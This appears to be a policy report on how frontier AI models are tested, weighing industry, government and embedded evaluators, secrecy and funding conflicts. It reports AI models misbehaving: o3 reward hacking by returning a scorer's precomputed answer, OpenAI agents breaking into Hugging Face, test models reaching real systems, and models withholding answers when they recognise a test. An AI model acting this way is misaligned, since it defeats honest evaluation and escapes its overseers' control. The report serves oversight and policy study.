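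The founders face a legal risk of their own, since a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and to improve them more slowly. The White House accord of 29 September may help them, because it provides for regular meetings at which the signatories establish safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this provision could serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for, and could be the most important part of the document. But the accord is voluntary, and a court might not accept it as a defence. Meta and Nvidia, which are not among SAFA's founders, also signed the accord, so the meetings could bring them into setting standards.

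By early December 2026 none of the three founders had publicly confirmed that SAFA had opened, and Stan had noted in September that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Hassabis no longer runs the company that would have to submit its models. He stepped down from leading Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, with more time for policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he was the best-known technology figure to back AI principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace. Under the principles, developers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the principles are not meant to shape regulation and don't create a tester.

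### How the Frontier Model Forum differs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on how to run evaluations, supports safety research, and lets members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It does not pass or fail models, and a company can belong to it without letting any outsider test its products.

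SAFA's planners want a body that has more power to carry out its decisions and could take part directly in testing and evaluation. In principle, the Forum helps companies improve their own tests, while SAFA would set tests that a company might fail. 李 cites one person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about a risk by founding a new body. That suspicion seems fair until SAFA publishes a protocol that one of its founders' models could fail.

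### Private tests in biology

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that measured uplift directly. The 153 volunteers had little laboratory experience. Some could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Between June and August 2025 they worked on tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, a method of producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a flattering measure of success afterwards.

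Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI help slightly lowering the success rate, having no effect on it, or raising it substantially.

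This result offers only limited reassurance. So few people finished the workflow that a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from about 9 percentage points against the AI group to about 6 points in its favour. If AI had nearly doubled a novice's chance of finishing, from 6.6% to about 12.7%, the trial could easily have missed it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. It does make it unlikely that those older models turned most beginners into competent virologists within a summer.

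SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, used a much cheaper method. Its Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues described in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment has failed. The answers are hard to find with a web search. Each question has several statements, and a person or model must judge all of them correctly to get the mark.

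Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since, so this score is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

o3 came out only two months before the trial began, so models of the same generation could beat specialists on a written test yet gave beginners no clear advantage in the lab. Beginners may not know which details to ask about or be able to tell when the model is wrong. Much of the difficulty may also lie in handling cells and liquids, which takes more than advice. The virology test may be a better measure of how much a model helps a trained biologist, who already has those skills and gets stuck on a particular fault. Testers therefore need both methods and should say which kind of attacker each one represents.

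None of this work needed a security clearance, but neither group could know whether its tasks included the steps where past weapons programmes had failed.

### A private test on a real network

Private researchers have also tested cyberattacks outside a simulation. In December 2025 Lin, Jones, Jasper and colleagues published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. In a penetration test, a network's owner lets people attack it to find its weaknesses. The researchers had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. One agent, ARTEMIS, ran on software built for the study, which directed several smaller agents at once and checked their findings before submitting them.

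ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Agents that used other software generally did worse than most of the humans. A tester who tried only an off-the-shelf agent would have concluded that the danger was much lower.

Capability evaluations take so much skilled work because a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester hasn't found the right tools and instructions. A tester has perhaps 30 days to experiment before a release, while attackers have months afterward. AI companies and specialist private firms have an advantage here because they build AI agents for a living.

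The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and let through some actions they would normally have stopped. The study is more realistic than a test on a simulated network, but like the British test of Mythos Preview, it leaves open how well an AI agent would do against defenders who were trying to remove it from the network.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

A tester's result can depend on how it counts, even when the experiment is sound. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has had this problem with models that cheat. In a June 2025 post, it reported that o3 had engaged in "reward hacking", which means raising the score without doing the work, in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and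 returned that answer.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, succeeding honestly in 50, cheating in 20 and failing in 30. Its success rate is 50% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the tester discards the runs with cheating. The model would therefore fall below a 60% threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two. METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 also depended on the scoring rule, and METR did not regard its figures as robust.

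The right way to score cheating depends on what the test is for. A test of whether a model can do research should count cheating as failure, because the research didn't get done. In a cyber test, breaking into the scoring program is a sign of hacking skill, so counting it as an ordinary failure would hide the skill the tester is looking for. The safest course is to report honest successes and cheating separately, and to set the rule for the final verdict before the test begins.

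The biology trial shows a milder form of the same difficulty. The AI group had no advantage in completing the whole workflow, but it probably had a modest one in progressing through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues had named their main measure in advance and reported both results.

A standards body could improve testing a good deal just by settling questions like this for everyone. Each developer can now pick its own rule, so two companies' scores may differ only because they were counted differently. Writing a common rule takes statistical skill and agreement among rivals, but not access to secrets.

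### Staff, computing power and speed

Supporters of a private body expect it to hire better people. Most federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000 a year, and senior researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times as much. A body funded by the industry could match those salaries but would lose some of its independence. Politics has also made it harder for CAISI to hire. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to lead the centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who then became director, resigned in July after about three months. A private body could hire someone like Burns without White House approval.

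These problems are not inherent to government testing. The UK AISI, for example, has hired senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Better pay and political protection would remove much of CAISI's disadvantage.

Computing power is a fairly small obstacle for government testers because a developer can give them free use of its model, which removes most of the cost. Without free use, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a run that used the full 50 million tokens allowed in UK AISI's cyber tests would cost $500, and five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost $250,000. Forty tests on that scale would use up CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. Money matters more for paying the staff who build the tests and for running trials that need volunteers and a laboratory.

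The companies also have knowledge that outsiders would take a long time to rebuild. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and now need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control. A standards body could compare those systems and require every company to adopt the best version. It could start work much faster than an agency that had to develop its methods from scratch, but it could also overlook the same risks the companies overlook.

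A private body could sign contracts and hire specialists more quickly than a federal agency, but it could not speed up biological experiments. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published six months later, by which time newer models had overtaken the ones they had tested. A trial like theirs would not fit into a 30-day review. A well-funded standards body could instead run trials all year on models already on sale, find out which quick tests best predict how much a model improves people's performance, and then use those tests on unreleased models with more confidence. This would probably be the best use of the industry's money, since no tester can yet say how well a model's virology score predicts people's success in the laboratory.

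However well funded it is, a private organisation can get classified information only if a government agency sponsors its clearances and agrees that its staff need the information. Clearances also normally go only to American citizens, which would exclude many leading AI researchers.

Uncleared testers would find it hard to notice their own mistakes. If their nuclear questions missed the step where weapon builders get stuck, a dangerous model could get a low score and the team would have no reason to look again. A company could also delay a useful model because of answers that a weapons scientist would recognise as nonsense.

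The standards body could reduce this problem by employing a small team with security clearances, as defence contractors do. The team could help an agency run its test and report back to the body whatever the agency agreed to release, such as a warning that a subject needed a stronger filter. The agency would still choose what the team saw, and could end the arrangement by withdrawing the clearances.

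## Access to models and secrecy of results

Testers with a security clearance can see classified government information, but they normally depend on the developer for access to the model. No federal law requires developers to provide a model before release, so most testers work on terms the developer has accepted.

### What a tester needs from the developer

A tester needs two versions of the model. Capability evaluations require one without safeguards, and safeguard tests require the planned product with every filter and monitor running. If the developer supplies only one version, the tester can run only one kind of test.

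The tester also benefits from seeing the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but the released product often hides or shortens them. The full record helps a tester investigate why a model got a virology question wrong. The model may have lacked a fact, or it may have recognised the question as a test (known as evaluation awareness) and withheld the correct answer. The record is not conclusive, since models do not always write down what drove an answer.

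Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testers also need access to models still in development. It points out that companies use new models internally, often long before release. A model that acted against its developer's wishes could run unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt the training of its successor. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research says the problem arose so early in development that a test of the final version could not have caught it.

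Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work, but the example is good. The argument is weaker for weapons, because a terrorist can use only a model that someone has released or stolen. A test of a nearly finished version should therefore catch most of the danger if the tester has enough time.

Testers often don't have enough time to review what they are given. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days there at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

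### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually had weak terms for access to models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes access that a company grants at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, for one release at a time. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so both know the government's side of these arrangements. A tester on such terms has to worry about losing access to the next model if its report is harsh.

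In September 2026 Amodei promised better terms, and Altman said OpenAI would match them. Each company would host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive employee-level access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted information.

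Other evaluators have less access than METR, which is at the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the middle level can also publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

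OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, when the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table takes the subjects from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the terms from Mother Jones, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
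|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to and can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | A narrower scope than METR proposed in October |
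| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Several researchers said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards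 exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the credible partners and useful investigations but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

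OpenAI has fair reasons to close some systems to outsiders, since staff messages contain personal matters and trade secrets as well as evidence about safety. But interviews with approved staff work best for problems the company already knows about, because it may not think to approve an engineer who has noticed an unreported fault. Apollo Research did get OpenAI to agree that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

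Most of the embedded work is also about alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. Much less of it is about whether a model would help a person build a weapon. Of the announced projects, only SecureBio's is specifically about weapons, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So embedded evaluators have so far done little that could replace the government's CBRN tests.

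### What each tester can lose

CAISI and UK AISI depend on the developers' consent too. A company that disliked one result could send its next model only a week before launch, or leave some of the safeguards on, and outsiders might never notice. In return for access, government testers can offer their knowledge of threats that the company doesn't know about. Since the export controls of June 2026, American developers have also had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

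The NSA depends less on developers' cooperation because it can assess a model that it has obtained in some other way. This works well for a model that is on sale or has published weights. For an unreleased model, the agency would normally still need the developer to cooperate.

Private evaluators have the least protection. The company they test chooses them, sets the scope and can decline to renew the arrangement. SAFA could improve on this by making access a condition of membership, though a member could still resign. Nguyen and colleagues suggest agreements lasting several years that tie the funding a company provides to access to its models, including internal ones, to make it harder for the company to withdraw either unnoticed. These agreements would not bind a company that never signed one.

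### Protecting the model from spies

Good access creates a security problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every frontier laboratory's unreleased models would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". A thief who copied a model's weights would get a frontier model without paying to train it and could run it without the developer's filters. The body's test results would show which model was best for a particular attack, and its records might describe unrepaired software flaws.

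Keeping copies of several developers' models in one place makes it much more likely that all of them will be stolen. Suppose that five developers each face a 10% chance that their newest model will be stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that all five models are stolen is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that a standards body keeps copies of all five and also faces a 10% chance of a theft that takes all of them. The chance that all five are stolen rises to about 10%, and the expected number stolen rises from 0.5 to 0.95. These probabilities are invented, but any similar numbers would also show a sharp rise in the chance of losing all five.

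The body could avoid most of this risk by not keeping copies. Its staff could work at each developer's offices, as OpenAI's assessors do, or use a remote connection that the developer closes after the test. But the developer would then control the computers and might be able to see the questions, which is a problem if the body wants to reuse those questions.

Government agencies have more experience guarding secrets, but they lose them too. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts believe came from the NSA. The WannaCry attack used one of them in May 2017 to lock computers around the world.

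### Containing the model during a test

A tester must also keep the model from reaching systems outside the test. If the tester sets up the practice network for a cyber test wrongly, the exercise can turn into a real attack. In 2026, models under test reached real systems in runs at Irregular, a private firm that carries out security tests for AI developers, and at UK AISI, a government institute. These failures show that neither private nor government testers are inherently safe.

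On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The National Law Review describes them as the first government effort of this kind. The agencies tell testers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They recommend sending all traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed addresses, planting "canaries" to detect an agent that has crossed its boundaries, and being able to shut down a misbehaving agent automatically. After an incident, testers should rebuild the affected systems and check that the new controls would have stopped the agent, for example by replaying what it did.

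The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for Super Intelligence) as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. This definition suits cyber tests, where hacking is part of the task. An agent causes an incident if it moves from the practice network it was told to attack to a real company's server, even if it uses the same technique on both.

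Some of the advice conflicts with protection against spies. The agencies want investigators to preserve any model weights and detailed logs they need to reconstruct what happened, but spies could steal any saved copy. A tester working on the developer's premises can leave the evidence there, but must then trust the developer not to alter it. To detect changes, the tester could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

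### How a private result becomes secret

Officials cannot classify a private body's report just because it reveals something dangerous. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets them classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The findings of a standards body that wrote its own questions and paid its own staff would normally meet none of these conditions.

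A finding usually becomes classified through contact with the government. An agency that commissions a test can use the contract to control the results. If an employee with a security clearance based a test question on a classified intelligence report, any answer sheet that revealed the report's contents would also be classified. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the government may treat a workable design as Restricted Data no matter who obtained it.

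Even a comparison can make part of a report secret. Suppose a testing body, using only public sources, finds that a model can suggest a way to keep a toxin stable in storage. An official then adds that a foreign weapons programme tried the same method. The original finding may still be unclassified, but the version with the official's comment is secret.

Nguyen and colleagues expect a frontier testing body to produce sensitive findings quickly. FINRA's history is little help, because its examinations of brokers have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. They argue that if the body handles such findings badly, it could become a branch of the intelligence services without the protections those services have. If it avoids sensitive subjects to prevent this, the United States may first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

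### One finding in three tiers

They propose agreeing on the rules before the first classified finding. A small cleared group within the intelligence community would use its knowledge of real threats to improve the test design, but the government would not write the tests. The body would then disclose results in three tiers: unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the laboratory, and classified details of the capability.

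In a hypothetical example, the body tests an unreleased model on a copy of a water company's network. In six of ten runs, the model gets from an office computer to the machines that control the pumps by using an unrepaired flaw in a common type of controller.

The public rating might state that the model can attack industrial systems without expert help and that the developer will restrict access until it has better safeguards. The rating would not name the controller or describe the attack route. A water company could still use it to justify doing its security work sooner.

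The developer would get the confidential findings, including the success rate, the full record of each run and the steps where the model got stuck. Without needing a security clearance, its engineers could use them to train a filter, look for customers whose requests follow the same pattern, and check the next version of the model.

In the classified tier, the agencies would add what only they know, such as whether a foreign service already exploits the flaw and which important water plants are exposed to it. Officials could then send back an unclassified request, for example to delay the launch by three weeks while the plants make repairs. The NNSA did something similar for Anthropic when it turned its nuclear knowledge into a list of indicators the company could use.

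The scheme leaves out at least one important party, the controller's manufacturer. It has to know about the flaw to repair it, but it is not part of the laboratory and may have no cleared staff. The body would need a separate rule that sets a deadline for warning manufacturers. Otherwise an agency that wanted to use the flaw against a foreign network could keep it in the classified tier.

People would also argue about which tier each fact belongs in. A developer has a reason to call an embarrassing result confidential, and an official is more likely to get into trouble for releasing too much than for classifying too much. Nguyen and colleagues want the tiers in place from the first day because national-security designations tend to expand when nobody has defined them. A fixed date for publishing the rating would also help, because neither side could then delay it by prolonging a dispute over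 the details.

### The halt in CAISI's publications

The American government has been publishing less. CAISI reportedly stopped publishing its model assessments in June, a halt meant to last only while officials put the executive order into effect. Hindustan Times reported that CAISI kept evaluating models internally, but analysts doubted that it would share its findings again if the security agencies gained more control.

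Officials finished the order's voluntary framework in early August. CAISI was still not publishing its research on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so the original reason for withholding it looks less convincing. CAISI did help write the October practices on incidents, but the research that compares models and exposes their weaknesses remained unpublished.

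Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. In the letter, which appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

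Secrecy does the most harm for the least benefit in cases like DeepSeek. Its weights are public, so a skilled attacker can find the weaknesses without CAISI. A small business looking for a cheap model probably can't, so it needs the warning.

The halt also took away one of CAISI's few ways of influencing developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over real outcomes. An agency that can't block a release can still publish a bad result that drives away the developer's customers, but only if officials allow it.

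### The unpublished framework

The White House has kept both its testing rules and the results secret, and the framework was still unpublished when CBS News covered it in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official had said in August that talks on the next steps were under way. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

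Officials have a good security reason to withhold some test results, since detailed results can help an attacker choose a model. Developers may also be more candid with a government tester if they know that what they say will stay private. Anthropic similarly says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to outside evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

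These arguments justify hiding test questions and attack methods, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the testing procedure's rules. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing how long an agency may keep a model, which officials may use it, or whether the developer can respond to a bad result. Developers and the public need to know these rules, including how tests are scored, to judge whether the testing is fair and to object to bad rules.

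By late 2026 METR was freer to publish what it found at Anthropic than CAISI was to publish its assessments of any developer's models. METR had to negotiate for that freedom. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A standards body would have to negotiate the same way with every developer it tested, including the companies that founded it.

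## Funding and political control of testers

SAFA's founders would also pay for much of its work, so they could influence a test without asking anyone to change a result. Government testers don't need the companies' money, but politicians set their budgets and choose their directors.

### How payment can bend a test

A developer that pays for its own test can choose a tester likely to give a favorable result. Suppose four firms are qualified to test a model's hacking skills, and one of them uses a weak agent that makes every model look harmless. The developer can hire that firm and get a low score without anyone lying.

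The companies can also influence the threshold if they fund the body that sets it. Suppose the body calls a model dangerous only if it succeeds in at least half of its attacks on a practice network. A model that succeeds in 40% of them would pass. But an attacker who made five independent attempts with that model would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting in at least once. The companies could defend the 50% threshold as a reasonable technical choice, and outsiders would struggle to prove that money influenced it.

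Testers that already have a contract want another. There are only a few frontier developers, so a tester with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. It can try to keep that client without inventing a score, because its staff can settle dozens of small decisions in the client's favour, such as whether to discard a failed run or spend another week improving the agent.

### Credit ratings before 2008

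Nguyen and colleagues call credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest American agencies, for these ratings. In the early 1970s both agencies began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, instead.

S&P began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1974, four years after Moody's did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors still paid S&P, but rose to match them once issuers paid. They rose only for bonds that promised S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality, which a general change in S&P's standards would not easily explain.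 The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before the change.

The worst failures involved bonds backed by home loans. Moody's and S&P gave many of these bonds their top rating, AAA, which traditionally meant a less than 1% chance of failure. Starting in July 2007, they downgraded the vast majority of those ratings to junk, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Analysts who reviewed the bonds risked being fired if they lost lucrative business, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*.

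Besides payment, the subcommittee blamed inaccurate models, a lack of resources, and federal rules that allowed some financial institutions to buy only highly rated securities. Those rules encouraged banks to seek top ratings and the agencies to provide them. Hassabis's plan could create similar pressure in its last stage, when a developer would need a pass to sell a model in the United States. A pass would then be worth far more, so developers would push harder to get one.

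The issuer-pays model has some points in its favour. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, points out that a contract between an agency and an issuer should improve the flow of non-public information. An AI developer may likewise be more open with a contractor it has hired. Klement, in *Are issuer paid ratings really better*, describes a 2023 study by Qin and Zhou, which found that S&P's ratings were more reliable and gave fewer false alarms than those of EJR, an agency paid by investors. But EJR is a single, much smaller agency, so S&P's advantage may have come from its greater resources.

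Reputation can also restrain a paid tester. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports critics' argument that payment by issuers distorts ratings to the extent that agencies don't fear penalties or damage to their reputation. That fear is probably weaker in AI testing. Defaults eventually expose a bad bond rating, but a tester could wrongly clear a model of biological risk without anyone noticing for years. Biological attacks are rare, and investigators may not learn which model an attacker used.

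### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence on what to do about this, because the researchers changed the rules for some factories and not others. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines a system that required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

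The state's pollution regulator certified the audit teams and renewed their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. Despite these rules, the market price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that auditors were making some of them up.

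The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
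- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low number. The new rules cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors, because firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones.

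The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This average drop was modest, but the reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, plants could undermine higher fees by bribing auditors. With checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient, because plants would choose whom to hire. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

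These results are a warning about two current plans. SAFA's proposed system for qualifying auditors resembles the certification Gujarat had when nearly a third of its audits were false. The signatories of the White House accord will choose and pay their own external auditors, as clients did under the system that failed in Gujarat.

The experiment can't show that a pool of industry money would work equally well, because the researchers raised the money themselves. AI tests also require more judgment than pollution readings. But some AI tests are easier to repeat, since a second tester can run the same tasks on the same saved version of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Repeating trials with volunteers to check the results would be much more expensive.

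### FINRA's fees and board

An industry can fund its own supervision without each company paying for its own result, as brokers do with their regulator, FINRA. Its main fees depend on a firm's revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff (FINRA, *2026 Annual Budget Summary*, 2026), so a broker can't lower its bill by finding a more lenient examiner.

FINRA had operating revenue of $1.663 billion in 2025. About 60% came from these regulatory fees, 23% from charges for services such as registration and exams, and 17% from contracts, mostly for work for other regulators (FINRA, *2025 Annual Financial Report*, 2026). FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC. It budgets as if it will collect no fines, so that its staff have no financial reason to impose them.

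An AI standards body could copy FINRA's fee formula more easily than its independence from any one member. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, while SAFA has three founders. If the three paid equal shares and one left, SAFA would lose a third of its income. FINRA's board aims to keep reserves of at least one year's spending. A reserve of that size would cover SAFA's lost income for three years. The founders could make SAFA more independent by funding this reserve before it tested anything.

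FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires the public governors to outnumber the industry governors, but with half the seats they still need another vote for a majority. Governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints all the other governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes. The current chair comes from a brokerage, Raymond James.

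A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a broker but may previously have worked for one. FINRA's current list of public governors includes a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief from Morgan Stanley, and two former heads of the SEC's trading and markets division. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* objects that many public governors arrive after long careers in the industry and that few are known mainly as investor advocates. PIABA is an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can check the governors' biographies.

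Some critics think the industry's money has made FINRA lenient. Kahn reports that when FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

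Hassabis wants independent technical experts and members of the open-source community on the AI body's board. These seats could have the same problem as FINRA's public seats, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Banning everyone who has would leave the board short of expertise. The body could instead bar board members from holding shares in a developer and require a waiting period between working for a developer and serving on the board, in either order. These rules would exclude fewer people and still remove the most direct conflicts.

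### Separate money for the specifications

Nguyen and colleagues think a better board is not enough, and want to separate three jobs and fund them differently. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that produces AI benchmarks. Research and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. One possible pairing is RAND, which has long done classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

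This plan protects the threshold, the part of a test that companies can influence most easily. Even an honest tester will pass a dangerous model if the rules allow it. Writing rules also costs much less than running laboratory trials, so a modest grant could support the work.

The industry could still influence results through the shared tools. If the software it paid for handled only short tasks, every tester who used it would miss a model's ability to carry out long attacks. Testers would need to be free to modify the tools or use their own.

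The plan also leaves open where the neutral money would come from. Private foundations could provide it, but some have financial ties to AI. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, holds a large stake in OpenAI. Congress could pay instead, which would protect the writers of the rules from company influence but expose them to political pressure.

### Political control of CAISI

CAISI is an example of that exposure. Its annual budget is $10 million. FINRA recorded $150 million in rebates for its member firms in 2025, enough to cover CAISI's budget for 15 years.

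The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Hindustan Times reported that Colin Burns lost the job within days of starting in April and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. Chris Fall resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since then.

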